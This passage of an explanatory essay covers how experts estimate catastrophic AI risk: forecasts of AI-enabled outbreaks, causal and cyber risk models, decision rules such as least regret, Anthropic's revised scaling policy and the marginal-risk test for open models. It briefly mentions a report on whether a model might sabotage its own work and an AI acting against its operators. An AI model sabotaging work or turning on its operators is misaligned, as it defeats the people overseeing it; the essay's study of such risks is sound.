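If *P(E)* is 0.3% and *P(E given C)* is 1.5%, then *P(C)* can be at most 20%, because a higher value would push *P(E)* above 0.3%. These figures are group medians, so they need not fit together as one person's beliefs would. That limit is consistent with most participants' expectation that AI would reach that level only after 2030. But OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested the model with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

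The test result does not establish that the risk is now 1.5%. An expert who imagines AI beating top virologists may also imagine that AI has advanced in many other ways, and part of the extra risk may come from those other advances. If so, the test result alone would raise the risk by less than the forecast implies.

A later survey gives some reason to think this happened. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had passed the test. The question was slightly broader, covering an accidental or deliberate outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was still 0.3%. The respondents were a different group, so the result doesn't prove that anyone ignored their own earlier forecast. But it suggests that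 a forecast like "if AI can do this, the risk will be five times higher" is an unreliable guide to what people will believe once AI can do it.

The median also doesn't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, so even the middle half of the estimates spans a factor of 200.

Parry and colleagues also asked their respondents to predict the result of a trial testing whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory work. Unlike the forecasts of a 2028 epidemic, these predictions can already be scored. The median forecaster expected 12% of the beginners with only the internet to complete three core tasks, and 27% of those who also had chatbots. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%, though the groups were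 so small that chance could explain some of the difference.

Forecasters expected AI to take much longer to pass a difficult written test than it did, and to be much more useful at the laboratory bench than it was. Learning of the second error did not change their views of the overall danger much. Of the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a future trial found that beginners succeeded five times as often with AI, they said they would put the risk at about 0.7%. That is only a little over double the original estimate, presumably because a human-caused outbreak requires several things besides laboratory skill.

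### From hazard to harm in a causal model

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as building a scenario that leads from a hazard to a harm, then estimating how likely and how severe the harm is. The hazard is the source of the danger, such as an AI system's skill at finding weaknesses in software. A high score on a test of that skill is only one input to the model, because it contains no information about who would misuse the skill, against whom, or with what success. A causal risk model sets out these factors explicitly.

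Take an invented case in which a criminal gang uses AI to disrupt hospitals across a country. The hazard is the AI system's ability to help. A modeller might divide the pathway from there into five steps:

1. The gang gets useful help from the AI system despite its safeguards.
2. It breaks into a company that supplies software to many hospitals.
3. Nobody notices in time to stop it.
4. The disruption spreads to hospitals across the country.
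5. The hospitals' backup procedures fail, and many patients die.

The modeller estimates the chance of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies:

*P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × …*

The word "given" in a conditional probability matters because earlier success is evidence of skill. A gang that has already broken into a well-defended supplier is probably skilled, so it is more likely than an average gang to stay hidden.

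Suppose experts can say only that each of the five steps has between a 0.1 and 0.5 chance of success. Multiplying the five chances gives an overall probability of anywhere from 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, to 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. The highest estimate is more than 3,000 times the lowest. With 100 attempts a year, the model would predict anything from one success in a thousand years to about three successes every year.

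Both extremes require all five estimates to be wrong in the same direction. If every value between 0.1 and 0.5 is equally likely and the steps' true values are unrelated, the errors partly cancel, and the product has a 90% chance of falling between roughly 0.0003 and 0.007, a wide but manageable factor of about 25. If the values rise and fall together, the 90% range is roughly 0.00002 to 0.025, a factor of about 1,000, even though the experts have given the same information about each step.

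The quantities in an AI risk model may well be correlated, because a system that is better than expected at one part of an attack will often be better at the others too. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current models nevertheless treat their estimates as independent, partly because modelling the relationships between them takes so much work. The number of pairs that might be related grows from 10 with five quantities to 45 with ten.

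Because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied, small improvements for attackers compound. If AI raised the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.3 at just one step, the overall probability would rise by half. If it did so at all five, the overall probability would be more than seven times as high, but still only about 0.0024. AI could therefore greatly increase a risk that remains small.

To get from probability to harm, a modeller adds how often people try and how much damage a success does:

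*expected annual harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success*

### From nuclear reactors to SaferAI's cyber models

Engineers developed this approach for nuclear and aerospace systems and call it probabilistic risk assessment. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large-scale attempt to use fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with an initial fault, such as a loss of coolant, and branches according to whether each safety system works.

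Jackson and colleagues point out that this approach relies on engineers knowing in advance most of the ways a system can fail. That is reasonable for a reactor with well-understood parts, but a general-purpose AI system can do things its developers never thought of, and its wrong answers may look just like right ones.

Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted the method for AI. They work systematically through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, its means of acting, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forwards from these features and backwards from possible harms, then place each risk in a band and record their assumptions. When the evidence is weak, a band reflects the uncertainty better than a figure with three decimal places, but it is less useful to a regulator who wants to know whether a new safeguard cuts a risk by 10% or by half.

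The research organisation SaferAI has gone further towards numerical estimates in its models of cyberattacks. In the method Jackson and colleagues describe, modellers first choose representative attacks according to the attacker, the target and the type of attack. They use historical data to estimate the risk without AI, then ask experts how an AI system's scores on two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench, should change each estimate. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws a random value for every uncertain quantity and calculates the damage, which gives a range for the expected annual damage.

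In these models, AI can increase the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, their chance of success at each step, and the damage each successful attack does. If it raised the number, the frequency, the overall chance of success and the damage per successful attack by a fifth each, total expected damage would roughly double. The modellers found that AI increased the risk across the types of attack they examined, sometimes by letting attackers do more difficult things, and sometimes by letting them attack more often or allowing less skilled people to join in.

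This is more informative than asking experts for one overall probability, because anyone can see which step they disagree with. But the crucial link, from a test score to success in a real attack, is still a matter of judgement. The laboratory trial is a warning about that kind of link, since forecasters expected far more practical benefit than the beginners got. (Several of Jackson's co-authors work at SaferAI, so their account of its models is not an independent review.)

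A different proposal, by Krystal Jackson and another group of colleagues, uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. The network can include defences as well as attacks, and is meant to estimate whether the risk has passed a set limit. The standard version can't contain loops, so it struggles to represent an attacker who changes tactics after a defender reacts. It can also quickly become unmanageable, because a variable that depends on ten yes-or-no questions needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations of answers.

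### Dark Speculation

All these models begin with scenarios that somebody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues, who worry most about the catastrophes nobody has imagined, propose a routine for thinking of more of them and then pricing them. They call it dark speculation, and it has three parts:

1. Teams write detailed narratives of possible catastrophes, including what causes what and what might limit the damage.
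2. Insurance underwriters, whose ordinary job is to assess risks and set the price of cover, estimate how likely each narrative is and how much it would cost.
3. Decision-makers combine the results into summary figures that inform their judgement.

The process then repeats, and over time it should move events from the unimagined group into the imagined one, where people can at least argue about their probability. Carpenter and colleagues also expect their procedure to reduce exaggerated fears, because people have to turn a frightening idea into a specific story, which an underwriter can examine and may find implausible.

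They want the writers and the underwriters to work independently. This makes sense because someone who has spent a month making a disaster believable is a poor judge of whether it will happen. They also recommend examining several categories of risk in parallel.

American terrorism insurance offers a precedent, because the federal programme requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One scenario specifies the date, hour and wind direction for a car bomb that spreads radioactive material from a named street corner in Atlanta. Insurers have to work out what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

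The precedent supports only part of the proposal. Insurers are asked to estimate only what the bomb would cost them, which they can do because they know which buildings and employees they cover. For an AI catastrophe, they would also have to estimate the probability, their experience with fires and floods would be of limited help, and they would know less about the damage. The routine could still be worth having for the narratives alone, since these, like other conditional threat models, are useful without agreed odds. But nobody can tell how many unimagined catastrophes remain after each round, so the summary figures would always leave out an unknown amount.

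### Ranking safeguards when the totals are unreliable

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, by Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out how much estimates of catastrophe depend on guesswork. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, by Jackson and colleagues including Lohn, draws on a workshop with 22 experts and suggests that agreement between models may matter more for decisions than the accuracy of any one total.

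Suppose one model puts expected damage from a type of attack at $2 billion a year and another puts it at $50 billion. In the first, better detection cuts the damage to $1 billion and staff training cuts it to $1.6 billion. In the second, detection cuts it to $30 billion and training to $45 billion. The models' damage estimates differ by a factor of 25, but detection reduces damage more in both. If the two measures cost about the same, an official could choose between them without knowing which estimate is right, but would need to know that to decide whether the problem deserves $5 billion of public money. The models' agreement is weaker evidence if the modellers share an assumption, because that assumption may be wrong.

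The experts at the workshop expected to need several models, since different questions call for different ones. They noted that records of real incidents are patchy, and that databases of software weaknesses usually do not record whether AI played a part. Attacks made without AI will also become harder to find as attackers adopt it for routine work. Researchers may then lack a natural baseline and have to measure AI's contribution through experiments with recruited participants.

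Workshop participants were sceptical about adding detail when data are poor. A model with 50 named steps contains many more guessed numbers than one with five, although it may look more scientific. Most models also describe a single moment, while real attackers and defenders adjust to each other, sometimes within hours.

No model covers every scenario, so participants thought many estimates were lower bounds on the total risk. This holds only if the estimates for the included scenarios are not too high. A sound lower bound can show that a danger is large enough to deserve attention, but not that an AI system is safe.

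Experts who can supply the estimates are also hard to find, because few people understand both a field such as virology and what current AI can do. Some researchers use language models in place of experts, and the models' answers have sometimes closely matched those of humans. This is cheap, but asking an AI system how dangerous AI systems are is somewhat circular. Matching human experts is also weak evidence of accuracy when the experts disagree with each other or, as with the laboratory trial, turn out to be wrong.

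The most serious problem is checking whether a model is right. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but AI risk models are meant to help prevent the catastrophes that would provide such a record. Modellers can instead test parts of a model by varying an uncertain estimate to see whether the conclusion changes, or by running a trial of a single step and comparing the result with the experts' prediction. These checks can expose a bad assumption, but they cannot show that the whole causal chain is correct.

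Even a good model will go out of date. Participants generally wanted modellers to record the evidence behind each assumption and revise the model when that evidence changes, for example after a much more capable AI system is released or a new kind of attack appears. They did not agree on how often to revise, and they doubted that such an under-resourced field could keep its models current.

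## Choosing safeguards without agreed probabilities

Companies and governments have to choose safeguards before anyone has reliable estimates of the risks. People who disagree about the probabilities can still favour the same safeguard if it is best across the whole range in dispute. Similarly, the same safeguard can be best under models that give different estimates of the total damage.

### A release decision

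A hypothetical company has built an AI model that could help both hackers and the people who defend against them. The company can release it openly for anyone to download, offer staged access (vetted users first, others later), or withhold it. Nobody knows whether the model would amplify the threat slightly or strongly. The losses below are invented, in arbitrary units, and include both the damage from attacks and the benefits given up by restricting the model.

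| Option | Cost if AI amplifies the threat little | Cost if it amplifies it strongly | Highest cost | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 0 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Staged access | 10 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Withholding | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40 |

(Withholding costs less under strong amplification because attacks would have wiped out some of the benefits anyway.)

The expected cost of an option is the average of its possible costs, weighted by their probabilities. If *p* is the probability of strong amplification, the expected costs are:

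- open release: *100p*
- staged access: *10 + 20p*
- withholding: *40 − 20p*

Open release has the lowest expected loss when *p* is below 12.5%, staged access when it is between 12.5% and 75%, and withholding when it is above 75%. Someone who thinks *p* is 20% and someone who thinks it is 70% should therefore both choose staged access.

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that policy should not be based on such probabilities because neither past experience nor theory provides a sound way to estimate the probability of human extinction by AI. This unreliability is a serious problem for a policy that makes sense at 4% but not at 2%. It matters less when the same choice is best from 12.5% to 75%, though a sceptic who puts *p* at 1% would still prefer open release.

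Worst-case precaution, also called maximin, needs no probabilities. The company picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss, which is again staged access, at 30. The weakness of this rule is that the choice depends only on each option's worst outcome. If the worst loss from open release were 31 instead of 100, the rule would still favour staged access, even though it would be 10 units worse in one case and only 1 unit better in the other.

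In *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, Farber (2022) calls maximin a blunt tool, particularly when precaution is expensive. He was advising US agencies on how to include catastrophes in cost-benefit analysis, and he saw promise in a rule that takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst outcomes. Officials have to decide which best case is plausible enough to consider, which worst case is worth considering, and how pessimistic to be. With a weight *α* on the worst case, open release scores *100α*, staged access *10 + 20α* and withholding *20 + 20α*, where lower scores are better. Staged access beats open release if *α* is above 12.5%. It always beats withholding, even though withholding is the better choice for anyone certain of strong amplification, because the rule ignores which circumstances produce each option's best and worst outcomes.

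The least-regret rule compares the options under the same circumstances. An option's regret is how much greater its loss is than that of the best option in those circumstances. Open release is best if amplification turns out to be weak, and withholding is best if it turns out to be strong. The loss from staged access is 10 greater than the best option's in both cases, so its maximum regret is 10, compared with 40 for withholding and 80 for open release. Staged access is therefore the least-regret choice, even though it is not the best option in either case.

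### Changing one cost

The rules give the same answer largely because of the invented figures. If the company vetted users badly and attackers got the model anyway, staged access might cost 70 rather than 30 under strong amplification. Its highest cost would then be 70 and its greatest regret 50, both worse than withholding, for which each is 40. Staged access would still have the lowest expected cost, but only if *p* were between 25% and 37.5%.

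The rules switch at different points. Worst-case precaution favours withholding once that cost rises above 40, and least regret does so above 60. Above 80, staged access no longer has the lowest expected cost at any probability. The company would therefore learn more by hiring people to test how easily attackers can get past its vetting than by arguing further about *p*.

### Robust decision making

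Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed a method for doing this on a much larger scale. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast it with the usual practice of agreeing on a forecast and then choosing the best response. When the forecast is in dispute, that practice can lead to gridlock, because people argue about projections instead of solutions. It can also lead to overconfidence, because the chosen plan may fail if the future turns out differently. Their alternative, robust decision making, begins with the plans:

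1. List the options, the goals and the main uncertainties, with the people who have a stake in the decision.
2. Run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, each time with different assumptions about the future, and record how each option performs.
3. Find the futures in which each option fails, and work out what they have in common.
4. Revise the options to deal with those failures, weigh the improvement against its cost, and repeat.

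A robust option does reasonably well across many futures compared with the alternatives, even if it is not the best in any of them.

Southern California's Inland Empire Utilities Agency tried the method on a long-range water plan that had ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 simulated futures. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate, and this happened in about 120 of the futures. The plan did poorly when rainfall fell by at least 10%, less of the rain reached groundwater, and climate change reduced imported supplies more than expected. It could still work if only one or two of these happened.

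The researchers then tested a version in which the agency checked supply and demand every five years and took further action if the gap grew too large. With the same early investments, this reduced the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version with extra recycling and water storage, which failed in 25 futures. This plan won support even from people who doubted climate change, because they did not have to accept a forecast of it. The results do not mean that the original plan had a 60% chance of failing, because nobody had established how likely each future was.

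In the release example, a company could revise staged access in a similar way, widening access if it finds little misuse and narrowing it if it finds a lot. It couldn't reverse an open release, because it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. But a water agency can simulate rainfall with far more confidence than anyone can simulate the spread of AI-related harm. For AI, much of the value probably lies in identifying the assumptions that would make a plan fail.

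### Precaution, invented disasters and missing futures

One objection to precaution is that it has downsides too. Withholding a model from attackers also keeps it from defenders and medical researchers. According to Farber, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, accepts versions of it for catastrophes. The mildest only requires regulators to consider very unlikely disasters. A stronger version has them buy a margin of safety, like insurance, with its size depending on the price. The strongest has them try to eliminate the worst case. The insurance version largely answers the objection because it takes the downsides of precaution into account. Least regret also takes them into account, which is why withholding has a regret of 40.

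Another objection is that people can invent worst cases without limit, and the choice depends entirely on the worst one proposed so far. If we add to the release example a future in which any release causes a loss of 1,000 and withholding causes a loss of 20, worst-case precaution now favours withholding. If someone then imagines a pandemic that only the withheld model could have stopped, and puts the loss from withholding at 2,000, the rule favours release.

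Farber's answer is to consider only worst cases that are worth considering. A conditional threat model can help identify them because it requires a plausible route from the AI system to the harm. But dismissing a scenario as too far-fetched amounts to giving it a very low probability, so the rule still requires some judgement about what is likely, even though it doesn't require exact odds.

Some economists would call it irrational to treat unknown odds differently from known ones. In a classic experiment, one urn holds equal numbers of red and blue balls and another holds an unknown mixture. Most people prefer to bet on the known urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. This looks inconsistent, because anyone who thinks the unknown urn has fewer red balls should prefer it when betting on blue. Farber thinks such caution is more reasonable outside the laboratory. If two models of a danger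 contradict each other, perhaps nobody understands it, and something may happen that neither model includes.

A finding that an option is robust applies only to the futures that analysts chose to test. In 2007, when the US Congress was deciding whether to renew the federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury concluded that renewal would cost taxpayers money. Their analyses left out the most important futures because they assumed that, without the guarantee, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues report that RAND varied 17 uncertain quantities, including the share of uninsured losses that Congress would pay, from none to all, and found that renewal would save money over a wide range of assumptions.

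Testing a wider range of futures works well when people know what they disagree about. It is harder for AI because, as Carpenter and colleagues argue, nobody can list all the relevant events. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), RAND's Brian Jackson recommends resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from AI-related disruption, as a hedge across four futures between radical abundance and cataclysm. All four assume that advanced AI brings large benefits, so someone who thinks AI is mostly hype would want to add a fifth. Resilience might help there too, since good backup procedures make a hospital better prepared for any computer failure. But resilience would not be enough if society could not recover from the first serious event.

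### Capability thresholds and dangers that tests cannot rule out

AI companies have often handled disputed odds with "if-then" commitments to introduce specified safeguards if a model reaches a specified capability threshold. People can agree on such a rule without agreeing on when, or whether, a model will reach the threshold. Anthropic (2026) describes this if-then approach as the principle behind its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework it first published in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

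Thresholds are hard to word so that everyone reads them the same way. The February edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In an April update on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) explained that it meant the rate of capability improvement.

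Testing whether a model has reached a threshold is harder still. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results. In such cases, Anthropic adds the safeguards as a precaution. The set it activated in May 2025 includes filters to block dangerous questions and answers, and is aimed mainly at people with modest resources who might seek chemical or biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* found that several other developers added safeguards that year because of similar doubts.

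A company can say it "cannot rule out" a danger without claiming that the danger is probable. Lohn explains the difference with a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the person's "belief" in rolling a star is about 17%. As many as four sides could have stars, so the "plausibility" of rolling one is about 67%. Someone who guesses that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would put the probability at 33%. The gap between 17% and 67% is due to ignorance of the hidden sides, and it would shrink with each further side the person saw.

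A single probability can conceal how little evidence is behind it. In one of Lohn's examples, an expert has 25% certainty that a catastrophe will happen, 75% certainty that it won't, and no ignorance. Another has 0.1% certainty that it will, 0.3% certainty that it won't, and 99.6% ignorance. Both could give the probability as 25%, but the second expert has hardly any evidence either way. Lohn recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is for a danger and how strong it is against it. The phrase "could not rule out" describes only the evidence against a danger.

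Acting on that answer makes sense when the safeguards are a small burden compared with the possible harm. If the evidence on strong amplification in the release example were like the evidence about the die, staged access would have the lowest expected loss at both 17% and 67%. Lohn warns, however, that belief and plausibility do not always bound a probability, especially when experts conflict. The practice is harder to defend when the safeguards are burdensome, because a time might come when almost no capable model can be ruled safe. It also does little to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help convince other companies and governments to act, but found that its own uncertainty weakened the case.

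A company can also respond to doubt with a less burdensome measure. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It did not have to settle whether the model had crossed the threshold before publishing a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

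### Anthropic's changed pledge to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy contained a much more expensive commitment. The company would not train or release models unless it had adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did, so it might have had to pause. On 24 February 2026 it replaced this with a narrower promise. Under the new version of Anthropic's policy, the company will delay highly capable models for safety reasons in two situations:

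- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay as needed until it matches their overall reduction of risk.

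Neither of Anthropic's conditions for pausing covers a close race against a careless competitor, when pausing would set a company back most and safety might matter most. The conditions are also hard to check, and Anthropic says that in many cases it will lack enough information and have to use its judgement. If every leading company adopted the same rule, each could keep developing AI because the others were doing so.

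Anthropic argues that total risk depends on the whole industry. It says that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. An executive also told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The argument is reasonable if Anthropic really is more careful than its competitors and does more to reduce the danger than to speed up the race, but any company could say the same about itself.

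Outside reactions were mixed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports a rather negative first reaction but points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. The company also promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models, with outside review in some cases. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic has replaced hard commitments with its own judgement that the benefits exceed the risks, though he thinks it better to abandon a promise openly than to break it quietly later. In April Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, but this does little to answer the complaint because it is not a promise that outsiders can hold the company to.

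Anthropic kept the safeguards from May 2025, whose cost it says was reasonable, but not the pledge that could have made it fall behind competitors. This is only one company, but it suggests that competition puts the most pressure on the commitments that matter most in an emergency. Anthropic now thinks the best way to apply its recommendations across the industry is probably for third parties to decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether their arguments are good enough.

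### RAND's panel on legal and policy measures

Specialists are not very hopeful about outside rules either. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a RAND Delphi study of 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy. The experts assessed 11 categories of measures that might motivate AI developers to make catastrophes less likely, in three rounds in January and February 2025. They rated most categories as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and grew more sceptical about the feasibility of most of them by the end.

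The two most promising categories were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may carry out which activities were among the least promising. The panel thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years, so Romanosky and colleagues suggest concentrating on measures that do not depend on such action. Examples include well-designed disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours, which protect researchers who look for dangers in AI systems from legal action.

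A measure with a low rating might still work if a government adopted it, since the experts were also judging whether it was feasible. The sample was also only 24 people in one country, who can't represent expert opinion in general. They answered months before California passed SB 53 and a year before Anthropic dropped its pledge, which might have made some of them less confident in voluntary standards. Their support for disclosure fits more easily with the disagreement about odds, because people who find and report problems can help establish whether AI amplifies a threat a little or strongly.

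## The argument that AI amplifies existing threats

People who disagree about how much AI amplifies a danger usually disagree about one link in a longer argument. For deliberate harm, the argument has four premises:

1. Some people want to do serious harm.
2. Many of them can't, or can't do as much as they would like, because they lack something, such as knowledge, skill, time or helpers.
3. AI supplies some of what they lack, more easily than anything else available to them.
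4. Defences do not improve enough to make up the difference.

If all four are true, AI makes serious harm more likely, more severe or both, though not necessarily by much. Willis and colleagues compared AI to petrol poured on a fire but found too little evidence that it would lead to a global catastrophe within the 30 years they considered.

They chose that comparison because an AI system, unlike an asteroid that hits a city, does harm only through something else, such as a weapon, a power grid or a person who trusts its advice.

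Willis and colleagues also describe how an AI system could cause harm without anyone's hostile intent, by failing in a way that people find hard to avoid, detect or correct. As a warning, they cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in one day in 2012 because nobody had noticed a fault in its new high-speed trading software. Accidents like this don't depend on the first three premises, only on people connecting AI to systems whose failure is dangerous.

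### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

FAS breaks risk down with a formula that is common in American national security work:

*Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence*

Threat covers the people or organisations that might do harm, and FAS expresses it as their intent multiplied by their capability. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence is the harm that follows.

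The formula is much the same as the expected-harm calculation in causal risk models if threat is measured as the number of attempts, vulnerability as the chance that an attempt succeeds, and consequence as the harm per success.

FAS uses the formula mainly to look for places to intervene. Vaccination greatly reduced the risk from polio by making people less susceptible to it, although the virus still exists. Hotlines between nuclear powers made a war through misunderstanding less likely, and treaties such as New START limited the damage a war could do by limiting the number of weapons. AI could push each factor in either direction:

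| Factor | How AI could raise it | How AI could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Gives attackers knowledge or labour they lack; might act against its own operators | Helps investigators find attackers sooner |
| Vulnerability | Adds systems that few people understand and that outsiders can tamper with | Helps defenders find and repair weaknesses |
| Consequence | Speeds events up and connects systems that used to be separate | Gives earlier warning and speeds up the response |

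Willis and colleagues name four more specific pathways. AI could create new knowledge and abilities, obscure the reasoning behind decisions, add new points of failure, and open new ways to attack computers. New knowledge mostly raises the threat, while added points of failure and new ways to attack computers raise vulnerability.

Obscured reasoning is harder to classify. In one scenario, an AI system wrongly reports a nuclear attack and a national leader orders retaliation. In another, a government starts a nuclear war because it overestimates how well its sensors and AI can find and destroy the enemy's weapons. AI can therefore amplify a danger even when it works poorly, if someone powerful believes it works well.

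### Four mechanisms

The claim that AI makes attacks easier can mean several different things. Suppose a company starts selling an unusually good printer, and some buyers use it to forge banknotes. The printer could make forgery worse by four mechanisms:

- **More people become able to act.** Amateurs can now print notes that pass in a dimly lit bar.
- **Skilled people can do more.** Professional forgers make better notes with less work.
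- **Attacks become faster and more numerous.** A gang prints as many notes in a day as it used to print in a month.
- **The worst possible attack becomes worse.** Someone floods a country with notes that no bank can tell from real ones, and people stop accepting cash.

Evidence that AI amplifies a threat through one mechanism is weak evidence that it does so through the others. In counterfeiting, for example, even if a thousand amateurs can make passable banknotes, it does not follow that anyone can make a perfect one. Different mechanisms also need different remedies. A printer that refuses to copy banknotes will stop most amateurs, but a professional may know how to modify it.

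FAS describes AI as mainly a "capability multiplier" that improves existing means of coercion rather than creating wholly new forms of violence. This description fits the first three mechanisms better than the fourth. Only the fourth raises the upper limit on harm, so it is the most clearly connected to catastrophe.

The number of attacks also matters if a few of them escalate into catastrophes. If one attack in 10,000 does so, 100 attacks a year create about a 1% annual chance of a catastrophe. With 1,000 attacks a year, the chance is nearly 10%, even though no single attack has become more dangerous.

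### The steps that AI leaves unchanged

Suppose an attack needs five steps, and each has a 0.2 chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded. The table shows how the overall chance changes as AI improves some of the steps. In the last two rows, one step is much harder than the others and AI does not help with it.

| Chances of the five steps | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|
| All five at 0.2 | 0.00032 |
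| One doubled to 0.4 | 0.00064 |
| All five doubled to 0.4 | 0.01024 |
| One at 0.01, four at 0.2 | 0.000016 |
| One at 0.01, four certain | 0.01 |

Doubling the probability of success at one of the five steps doubles the overall probability, and doubling it at all five multiplies the overall probability by 32. But if the probability at one step stays at 0.01, the overall probability can never exceed 0.01, however much AI helps with the rest. The size of the danger therefore depends on which steps AI leaves unchanged and how hard they are. An unchanged step that nine in ten attackers would get through anyway offers little protection.

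A bottleneck limits the final chance of success but doesn't prevent a large increase in it. The chance rises 625-fold between the last two rows, though 99 attempts in 100 still fail.

Willis and colleagues point out that an attacker needs physical tools as well as knowledge to make a chemical or biological weapon, so the tools are one example of a possible bottleneck.

Relying on a bottleneck has its own risks. A step with a 0.2 probability of success can improve at most fivefold, but one with a probability of 0.01 can improve a hundredfold, so an advance at the hardest step could do the most damage. Attackers may also avoid the step by hiring someone or choosing a different route. The limit of 0.01 applies to each attempt, so a thousand attempts at that rate would still produce about ten successes.

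*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps the routes to several kinds of catastrophe in detail, so that people can plan tests and safeguards for each stage. The arithmetic is a reason to give priority to safeguards that keep a hard step hard, and to test whether AI helps with that step before testing the easy ones.

### The marginal-risk test

The third premise compares AI with whatever attackers could already use. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned that comparison into a test. They were concerned with models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that other people can run and alter it. Their question was how much such a model adds to the risk of deliberate misuse, compared with closed models or with older technology such as web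 search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, summarises the test in six steps:

1. Specify the threat model.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that exist without them.
4. Present evidence or analysis of the extra risk.
5. Assess how difficult it would be to defend against the extra risk.
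6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

If a model writes convincing fake invoices, the analysis of existing defences would cover how many accounts departments already phone suppliers before paying, and the assessment of new defences would cover how easily the rest could start.

Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that most earlier studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk. They also thought the framework explained why researchers kept disagreeing, since different studies had covered different steps. One researcher might show that a model gives dangerous advice, and another that the same advice is already in libraries. Both could be correct without having measured how much risk the model adds.

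The test is a good check on alarming demonstrations, but its results can go out of date. Kapoor and colleagues wrote about the research available in February 2024, and they expected the risk to change as models and defences changed.

The result also depends on the baseline. If a closed model already helps attackers a great deal, an equally capable open model may add little risk, even though AI as a whole has added a lot. Similarly, if each of ten successive models raises a risk by 10% over the one before, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but the total will have grown to about 2.6 times its original level. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, would show the cumulative change.

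### How few people want a catastrophe

A serious objection to the first premise is that very few people want to kill thousands of strangers. If intent is close to zero, multiplying it by a greater capability still gives a small risk. The scarcity of intent explains why many things a determined person could do hardly ever happen.

Few people have both the intent and the skill to cause a mass disaster, but AI could increase their number. Suppose that in a country of 100 million people, 100 want to cause such a disaster and 10,000 have the skills to do it. If skill and intent are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.01, so there is about a 1% chance that even one such person exists. If AI gives the necessary skills to a million people, the expected number rises 100-fold to one, even though nobody has become more malicious.

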